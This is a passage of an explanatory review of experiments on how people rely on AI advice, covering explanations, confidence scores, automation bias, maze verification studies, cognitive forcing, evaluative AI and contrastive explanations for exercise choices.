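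Few participants described a rule this strict, and the reviews that were hard for the AI may also have been hard for people. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written accounts of how participants had worked with the AI. Ninety mentioned its confidence, and 24 of these described a threshold, usually above 80%, below which they became distrustful. About the same share of participants mentioned confidence with and without explanations.

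Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 had used the highlighted words to read faster, but someone who reads only the words that support the recommendation is likely to miss a sentence that contradicts it.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI reported high certainty than when it reported low certainty (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Seeing an explanation made no measurable difference to their confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make people more accurate than they were with the prediction alone.

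Confidence scores are also an imperfect guide to which advice is wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the neural network's scores at first matched its accuracy poorly, and the researchers had to correct them using a separate set of reviews. An AI may also become less accurate on unfamiliar cases without its confidence scores falling. Even if recommendations with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, users can't tell from the score which ones are wrong.

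### What could a perfect user have achieved?

Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind. The ideal decision-maker chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

An invented example shows how the method works. A loan officer and an AI disagree on 100 applications. Each decision has only two options, so either the officer or the AI is right each time. The AI is right on 48 of the 60 ordinary applications but only 12 of the 40 unusual ones. The officer follows the AI on 70 applications, 50 ordinary and 20 unusual.

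| Policy | Times it follows the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 48 + 12 = 60 |
| Follow the AI on ordinary applications only | 60 | 48 + 28 = 76 |
| Best possible choice of 70 applications | 70 | 48 + 3 + 21 = 72 |
| The officer's actual choices | 70 | 40 + 2 + 6 + 14 = 62 |

Guo and colleagues call the first score the rational baseline, the best anyone could do by always relying on the AI or always relying on their own judgment. They call the second the rational benchmark, the best possible score with the available information. The 16-point gap between them is the most the officer could gain by deciding case by case which to rely on.

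The officer falls 14 points short of the benchmark. Following the AI 70 times instead of 60 accounts for 4 of those points, because even a perfect choice of 70 applications would score only 72. This is the *reliance loss*. The other 10 points are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong applications. As shares of the possible gain, the losses are:

reliance loss = (76 − 72) ÷ 16 = 25%

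discrimination loss = (72 − 62) ÷ 16 ≈ 63%

Warning the officer to trust the AI less could recover only the smaller loss. To recover the larger one, the officer would need help recognising unusual applications.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the LSAT experiment. As Bansal and colleagues had suspected, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

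The exact size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Every question is worded differently, so the researchers could not observe how often the AI was right on many identical cases. Their main estimate treats each question as its own category, which sets the benchmark too high because it in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance. They also calculated a stricter estimate that grouped similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

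The same method shows that researchers could learn little about complementary performance from the hotel-review task, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from considering the participants' answers. People who learned how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, although the two groups had similar reliance losses. This is surprising because an overall accuracy figure can't show which recommendations are wrong. Perhaps people who knew that the AI was usually right overruled it only when they had a strong reason.

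### Random highlights also raised accuracy

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, asked how much an explanation could help in principle. A program calculates an explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both, and knows how they relate to the truth, learns nothing new from it. Explanations can help only because real people overlook information or don't know what it means.

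This suggests that before building an explanation, researchers can test how well people decide without it, then calculate whether it contains useful information that people had missed. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, most of the explanations contained almost no such information. People can already tell that "delicious" is a compliment, so highlighting the word does not help them.

The effects were correspondingly small. On book reviews, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. On beer reviews, giving reasons for the top answer lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and giving reasons for both answers lowered it by about 2 points (95% interval 1 to 3). The contrastive format may therefore have slightly harmed accuracy on that task.

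Explanations seemed far more useful for spotting fake hotel reviews, where people had little idea what to look for:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The random highlights, which had no connection to the AI's reasoning, produced most of the gain that the real ones did. In the original study, people also accepted more of the AI's recommendations with random highlights than when they saw the recommendations alone. Since the AI was right 87% of the time, just agreeing more often would have made people more accurate. The real highlights contained information that participants lacked, so they may have helped in other ways too. But the intervals for real and random highlights overlap, and at most a small part of the gain is clearly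 due to what the highlights showed.

### Explanations designed around what people miss

If ordinary explanations often repeat what people already know, explanations that point out what they don't know might help more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, using a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting the data). Each of 421 people in the United States first estimated the prices of 12 houses without help, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's.

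The researchers collected estimates from other people who had no AI. They used these to calculate how much the AI's prediction could improve on a typical human estimate, then divided that improvement among the features of the house. The new explanation showed ordinary SHAP scores, which don't account for what the person already knows, but highlighted the features that contributed the most new information.

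The researchers disguised two of the six features so that people could not understand them. They relabelled the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. One AI used all six features, and another used only the four that people could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%.

With the first AI, advice without an explanation reduced people's errors by 5.96 percentage points. Ordinary SHAP scores did no better, at 5.88 points, but the version with highlights reduced errors by 6.94 points, and its 95% interval did not overlap with either of the others. With the second AI, which could add less to people's own knowledge, the highlighted version reduced errors by only 5.31 points, below that AI's average of 5.96 across all conditions.

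This is good evidence that the content of an explanation can matter. However, Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It disguised two features, which guaranteed that people lacked knowledge the AI could supply. In real work, designers would have to find out what users miss, and an experienced estate agent will miss different things from a first-time buyer.

### How people use their own intuition

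People also bring their own ideas about a task, which affect how they use an explanation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with an AI. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers identified three ways in which participants came to overrule the AI:

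- They had a strong feeling about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and so ignored a prediction of low income.
- They disagreed with how the AI had treated a feature, for example because it gave too much weight to someone's age.
- They saw a sign that this particular prediction was unreliable.

Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's advice, half with feature attributions and half with example-based explanations. The examples were the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers included extra mistakes, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

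| Task | Alone | With feature attributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People did better with examples than they or the AI did alone. Examples and feature attributions both helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, feature attributions made people less accurate than they had been without help, but examples did not. On the biographies, people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 75% of the time with examples and 41% with feature attributions.

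The participants' comments suggest why. On the biography task, the highlighted words drew people's attention before they had formed their own view, and one participant said the highlighting made them "think less". Other participants could not tell whether a feature's score was reasonable, so they deferred to the AI. Four times, participants on the biography task disagreed with an explanation but still accepted the AI's wrong prediction.

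Examples gave people a much clearer warning when they showed that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. Chen and colleagues counted 78 decisions in which people saw examples with wrong advice. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both examples. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55. No correct recommendation came with this warning, so it did not lead anyone to reject good advice.

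The examples also gave people new facts, since each included its true answer. An ideal decision-maker would already know how similar cases usually turn out, but the participants did not. They still had to use judgement, because copying the true answers of the most similar cases would have been right only about 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more carefully than usual. No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the results compare the two formats with each other but don't show whether either is better than advice alone.

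Other research on examples conflicts with this result. Wang and Yin found that examples did less than feature attributions to help people rely on the AI appropriately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, examples made people less likely to keep their own correct answers. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies used different kinds of example. A similar case that the AI got right reassures people and may persuade them to accept a wrong recommendation, while one that it got wrong warns them that it could be wrong again.

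### Automation bias

Researchers in aviation and medicine were studying *automation bias* long before explainable AI became popular. This is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other information, even when that information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, although its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

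Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often make an AI more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and can strengthen misplaced trust. People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Complicated explanations can overload them, while very simple ones may leave out the information needed to spot a mistake.

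First impressions can matter more than explanations. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who first saw the system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated it. Explanations made participants more confident but did not correct either first impression.

However, Romeo and Conti describe a set of maze experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions. They also discuss three studies that found no general automation bias among professionals or in public-sector decisions. Participants instead tended to accept advice that matched their existing beliefs and to doubt advice that did not. This confirmation bias calls for a different remedy from automation bias, because people need a reason to doubt their own opinions rather than the AI.

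The review may also overstate how common automation bias is, because Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance. Experiments that measured accuracy and found no such bias were less likely to qualify. They also excluded conference papers, which include many of the main experiments on explanations, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found conflicting results even among studies in which experts received a single recommendation. Only some of the experts showed automation bias, and explanations raised people's confidence in some systems but increased their doubts about another. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect these contradictions arise partly because researchers describe their tasks too vaguely and seldom test the people who would use the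 system.

In the November 2026 experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them reject wrong advice.

Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no sign that the advice was right, but people treated it as confirmation. Seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow right advice (74.7%, compared with 69.8% without them) and less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8%, compared with 41.9%).

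Participants were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. Across all conditions, they rejected about 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the right ones. But right recommendations were three times as common, so participants rejected more than two right recommendations for every wrong one. The group with both explanations and separate verdicts was the most accurate, at 66.9%, but would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

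*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When people answered questions with AI help, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. People can check such an explanation against the question, which they can't do with a score for how much a feature mattered to the model.

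## When can people use an explanation to catch the AI's mistakes?

People can use an explanation to catch an AI's mistakes when checking the explanation takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves. In experiments with large mazes, easy-to-check explanations reduced overreliance. Most explanations of AI decisions describe what influenced the model's answer, which doesn't give people an easy way to check whether the answer is right. People also skip checks they could easily make, so some researchers have tried delaying the AI's advice or leaving out its recommendation.

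### Finding an answer and checking one

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path through a large maze can mean exploring many dead ends, but anyone can follow the drawn path and check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

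A list of feature weights doesn't show people whether the AI's decision is right. For example, a bar chart may show a loan officer that an applicant's debt counted heavily towards refusal. The officer then knows what influenced the model, but still can't tell whether the applicant would repay. No explanation could settle that on the day of the decision, because repayment also depends on future events.

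Whether people can use an explanation to catch an AI's mistakes depends more on the task than on the explanation's format. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading that sentence. But suppose another AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, so users have to read beyond the highlighted text to catch the mistake.

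Fok and Weld also think it matters little whether an explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, even if the AI found the answer by some other method.

If people can check answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations show when it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone accepts those answers and works out the rest:

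accuracy = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. Two of the three exceptions come from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also did better than either the AI or people working alone.

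The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after seeing the results. The five successes also come from mazes and question-answering tasks, which differ from loans and criminal sentencing in many other ways.

### Partial checks and warning signs

Few explanations allow a complete check. Even a path through a maze can only prove that there is a way out, because if the path crosses a wall, another route may still exist. Fok and Weld therefore treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect that a path covering 90% of the route would still help, but that people checking which of three exits is nearest would need to see the shortest path to each.

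Some explanations expose a mistake without showing the right answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations have sometimes helped, but think they rarely do, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason. An explanation can also look wrong when the answer is right. Someone who notices that an explanation looks wrong still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

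Two experiments described earlier are harder to fit into Fok and Weld's argument. Chen and colleagues found that people who saw similar past cases, particularly cases the AI had got wrong, did better than either people or the AI alone. Guo and colleagues improved house-price estimates by highlighting features that people were likely to overlook. People could not verify the answer in either experiment. Fok and Weld could call these explanations partial checks, but if every helpful explanation counts as a partial check, no experiment could contradict their argument.

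### When is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed a similar idea into a model. They think people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the risk of being wrong if they simply accept the AI's answer.

In an invented example of the model's predictions, an AI is right 80% of the time and a person would spend up to 600 seconds to avoid a wrong answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is therefore as bad, on average, as losing 0.2 × 600 = 120 seconds. Checking takes the time needed to follow the path, plus the time needed to solve the maze in the 20% of cases where the path is wrong.

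| Strategy | Small maze (seconds) | Large maze (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer unchecked | 120 | 120 |
| Solve the maze alone | 15 | 180 |
| Check a path drawn on the maze | 5 + 3 = 8 | 20 + 36 = 56 |
| Check a path written as "left, up, right..." | 10 + 3 = 13 | 100 + 36 = 136 |

In the small maze, people have little reason to accept the answer unchecked, so an explanation makes little difference to overreliance. In the large maze, accepting the answer unchecked is the best use of time unless the AI draws its path. A written path doesn't change this because it takes too long to follow. But if being right were worth 900 seconds, people who accepted the answer unchecked would lose the equivalent of 180 seconds, and checking even the written path would be worthwhile.

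### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with 731 people in the United States, recruited through the research website Prolific. For each maze, a simulated AI recommended one of four exits. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time without its help. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the test.

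The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, and half also saw its path drawn on the maze. In each group, half the people worked on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, and the other half on mazes of 50 × 50. The second study added 170 people who saw written paths. In a later study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right.

The table shows how much overreliance fell. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, and a positive number means people followed fewer wrong recommendations.

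| Change | Fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path added to advice, 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn path added to advice, 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawn path added to advice, 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| The same, in the study with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Drawn path instead of written path, 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn path instead of written path, 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
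| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Drawn paths clearly reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, and the result held in a second group of participants. An unplanned analysis suggested that drawn paths also made people more accurate in those mazes. Written paths contained the same information but were no better than the recommendation alone. Higher pay also reduced overreliance, as the model predicts.

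The evidence about task difficulty is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that drawn paths would also help in the 25 × 25 mazes, but the results did not confirm this. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, but the model gives no threshold for difficulty in advance. The interval for the smallest mazes is also wide enough to include the effect in the largest ones, so the experiment can't rule out that drawn paths helped just as much in the smallest mazes.

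In another study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with advice alone for 100 credits and with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to measure how many credits people would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 more credits in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 ones, and about 19 more when the path was drawn than when it was written. This is good evidence that people value explanations that save them effort.

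The researchers also tested a version meant to make errors impossible to miss, in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong recommendation. People will evidently reject an answer when they know it is wrong. But a real system that could mark its own errors this reliably could also correct them, so the result is weak evidence about how explanations work in practice.

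### Where easy checks did not help

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI highlighted its answer in the text, much like the Einstein example. The effects did not look large, so the researchers stopped the experiments early and did not report the figures. They concluded that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. At least 17 of 57 people in one group said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

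That account fits the cost-benefit model, since an explanation can't save much effort on an easy task. But it also means the published results come from a task that suits the theory unusually well. A maze has one right answer, which anyone can check without special knowledge, and the faults in the AI's paths were always visible. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are rarely so good.

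### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) kept the explanation the same and changed how people reached it. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion about whether to follow the AI. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgement, for example with a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, so that the person has to think.

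The analysis included 199 US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and showed how well its suggested replacements matched the original ingredient's flavour and reduced carbohydrates.

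Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- They decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The study also included a condition without an AI, but none that gave advice without an explanation. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

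| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse than those without an AI when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also benefited less from the AI's good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with cognitive forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

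The AI's errors should have been fairly easy to spot, because each time its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which it had failed to recognise. People could compare the list with the photograph, yet those who saw the advice immediately still followed most of the wrong recommendations. Even an easy check helps only if people make it, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that willingness to engage with an explanation also matters.

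### What people thought of cognitive forcing

On average, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 vs. 3.91) and liked the system slightly less (3.62 vs. 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure participants' *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into two groups at the median. They concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helped the group with a high need for cognition, and might widen the gap between the two groups.

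The results support this only in part. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among those with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among those with a low need. The groups differed more on the complete task, which also required finding the best replacement. Success rose from 2% to 11% in the high-need group and from 3% to 6% in the low-need group, and only the first gain was statistically significant. However, only the high-need group trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

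Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, cite three 2024 studies warning that any gains from making people decide first may come from people agreeing with the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

### Loan approval and the enjoyment of thinking

Cau and Spano tested whether need for cognition matters when people see explanations immediately. They recruited 288 people through Prolific to accept or reject loan applications. Each person worked under one of six conditions: no AI, the AI's advice alone, or advice with similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. Everyone who had an AI also saw its confidence and its 83% accuracy on test data. After eight practice cases with feedback, participants judged eight more without feedback. The researchers chose these last eight so that the AI was right on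 only five.

When given explanations, people with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than people with a low need (p = 0.78), and did not find the task easier (p = 0.47). Both groups said the application itself mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

Cau and Spano suggest that differences related to need for cognition may appear only on easier tasks or with cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the trait did not change the effect of explanations in the largest mazes. But Cau and Spano also cite recent studies of job applications, art periods and exercise advice in which the trait often failed to predict results even with cognitive forcing. Need for cognition now looks like a poor basis for deciding who should get which interface.

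The experiment also shows that a confidence score can mislead people. The AI was right in two of the four test cases where its confidence was high and three of the four where its confidence was low. Yet the odds of people following the AI more than tripled when its confidence was high, and the type of explanation did not measurably change this.

No type of explanation clearly improved overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis suggested that counterfactuals helped people when the AI was wrong. The estimates imply that, compared with no AI, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision in those cases and made almost no difference when the AI was right. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. A new experiment should test whether counterfactuals help people catch errors, using AI advice alone as the comparison.

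### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In what he calls *evaluative AI*, the system need not recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which possibilities to consider and asks for the evidence for and against each. The evidence can also be contrastive, showing, for example, what favours one diagnosis over another.

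This differs from adding a contrastive explanation to ordinary advice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend", and counts answers to "Why A instead of B?" as part of it. The AI still picks A first, and the person reacts to that choice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) instead presents a demonstration tool for skin cancer images that shows the evidence for and against several diagnoses.

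The tool uses a measure called *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of evidence = log₂ [P(fact if true) ÷ P(fact if false)]

Suppose 40% of borrowers who default have missed an earlier payment, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of log₂(40/10) = 2 in favour of default. (Using a different base would only change the units.) If 30% of defaulters and 60% of repayers have a steady job, a steady job has a weight of log₂(30/60) = −1. For an applicant with both, a loan officer sees one fact for default and one against it, and can add what else they know about the applicant. The weights total 1, so together the two facts double the odds of default if they are independent within each group.

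*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this approach in two experiments. People who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong output than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. They were slightly more likely than that group to reject good advice, but significantly less likely than a third group, who saw an explanation without being told what the AI recommended. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) notes that people did not need more time to make these better decisions.

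These results are promising, but the experiments did not compare evaluative AI with a recommendation alone. The evidence also comes from a model, so when the model is wrong, much of the evidence may support the wrong decision. How the system presents the evidence could matter too. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* describes a version that shows no evidence until the person asks for it. This gives people the control that Miller wanted, but someone who never asks gets no help.

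### Explanations that reveal people's own limits

An explanation can also improve results by making people doubt themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in the journal *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments in which professionals chose which cases to hand over to an AI. They had to choose before seeing its answer, so they could not check it for mistakes. Half of them first saw three examples and graphs of how each input generally affected the AI's predictions. The other half saw only the examples.

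In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each estimated the listing prices of four apartments. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the real price. Agents without explanations overestimated their success rate by 43.3 percentage points, and those with explanations by 29.3. Most of the difference came from lower confidence, as agents with explanations were not significantly better at estimating prices.

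| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on cases agents kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on all cases | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The AI was much more accurate than the agents, so handing over more cases would have reduced the average error even if the agents had picked those cases at random. But random picking would not have reduced the error on the cases they kept, so the agents with explanations seem to have become better at recognising which apartments they would misjudge. The improvement did not appear when agents had to choose before seeing an apartment's details, which also suggests that they had not simply learned to estimate prices better.

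Participants still delegated too few cases to the AI. The average error would have been €113,524 if the AI had estimated every price, and €92,450 if the cases had been divided perfectly between participants and the AI.

In April 2025, the researchers repeated the test with finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 152. Explanations reduced overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points and raised the share of cases handed over from 53.5% to 59.1%. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

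Confidence fell most, from 67.5% to 61.0%, on loans that people usually judged badly, where lower confidence was appropriate. But it also fell, from 69.8% to 66.2%, on loans they usually judged well, even though people in an earlier test had judged 80.5% of these loans correctly. Explanations can therefore make experts less confident about cases they would handle well.

The loss of confidence occurred mainly among people who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own. The researchers did not assign people to agree or disagree with the AI, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result. If the finding holds, an explanation may be most useful when it surprises an expert, provided the AI's logic is sound. An AI that had learned a false pattern could make the same expert doubt a correct judgement.

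## Can contrastive explanations teach people to decide better on their own?

Contrastive explanations may teach people to decide better on their own, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment about choosing exercises. In that experiment, people who had seen contrastive explanations later made better decisions without help than people who had seen ordinary why explanations. But they were no better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice. An earlier study found no learning when contrastive explanations came with a recommendation.

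Buçinca and colleagues, who ran the exercise experiment in 2025, suspected that people learn little from why explanations because these do not address what the person has misunderstood. Someone who expected the AI to recommend resistance training gets reasons for pilates, but may not learn what is wrong with resistance training.

### How the program finds the difference

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who gets little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys group and indoor activities.

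An expert in exercise science ranked exercises for several fictional people. The researchers used the rankings to fit a model that scores how well an exercise suits a person's fitness, goals and preferences. The exercise with the highest score is the right answer. When the AI recommends that exercise, it is also the fact in the explanation.

To predict the foil, the researchers asked 20 laypeople to choose exercises without an AI and fitted the same kind of scoring model to their 100 answers. The foil is the wrong exercise that this model ranks highest, so it represents the most likely mistake. For Natalie, the AI recommended pilates and the foil was resistance training, which the screen described as "many people's choice".

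The program then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights:

difference = (weights × features of the fact) − (weights × features of the foil)

It does this subtraction separately for each feature. A positive result means the fact is better on that feature, and a negative result means the foil is. If the result is zero, the explanation leaves the feature out.

In the paper's example, a person wants to lose weight, the AI recommends running and the foil is pilates. Suppose the person also prefers to exercise indoors, and the weighted points are as follows (both the preference and the points are invented):

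| Feature | Running | Pilates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the person's fitness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Provides cardio exercise | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Takes place indoors | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A why explanation for running would include both fitness and cardio. The contrastive explanation leaves out fitness, because running and pilates suit the person's fitness equally well. It starts with an advantage of pilates, which is better for someone who likes to be indoors, and then gives the advantage of running, which is better for cardio.

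People would not learn much from the word "cardio" alone if they did not know that cardio exercise helps with weight loss, or that running is cardio and pilates is not. The language model GPT-4 adds these facts and writes the text. It does not choose the exercises or the points of comparison, so it has few opportunities to invent reasons. One of the researchers checked the texts and found only occasional confusion about whether a person preferred to be indoors or outdoors.

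### What people learned

The researchers recruited 800 US adults through Prolific and analysed data from 628. Participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people under one of five conditions, and finally for five more people without help. The simulated AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases (71.4%). In earlier tests, people without an AI were right about 30% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

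One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation with a why explanation. Two groups saw it with a contrastive explanation, one using the predicted foil and the other a foil picked at random. The last group chose an exercise first, and the AI then compared its recommendation with their choice. The table shows how each group did in the last five cases, adjusted for their accuracy in the first five.

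| Condition | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Why explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |

People who had seen predicted foils were 8 percentage points more accurate than people who had seen why explanations. The standardised mean difference was 0.35 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60), so the true effect could be small or substantial.

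The gain over having no AI was larger, at 15 points, but may be slightly inflated. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who were less than 20% accurate or who picked the same exercise more than half the time, but do not mention applying this rule to the group without an AI. The comparison between types of explanation is more reliable because the rule covered all of those groups.

People's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned. Those who saw the contrast only after choosing felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than those who saw predicted foils. Predicted foils helped people more if they were willing to consider other viewpoints. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about this willingness were right 52% of the time afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

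### Learning more did not help people catch errors

While people had the AI's help, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were right 58% of the time with why explanations, 56% with predicted foils and 57% when the contrast came after their own choice. All of them would have done better if they had accepted every recommendation.

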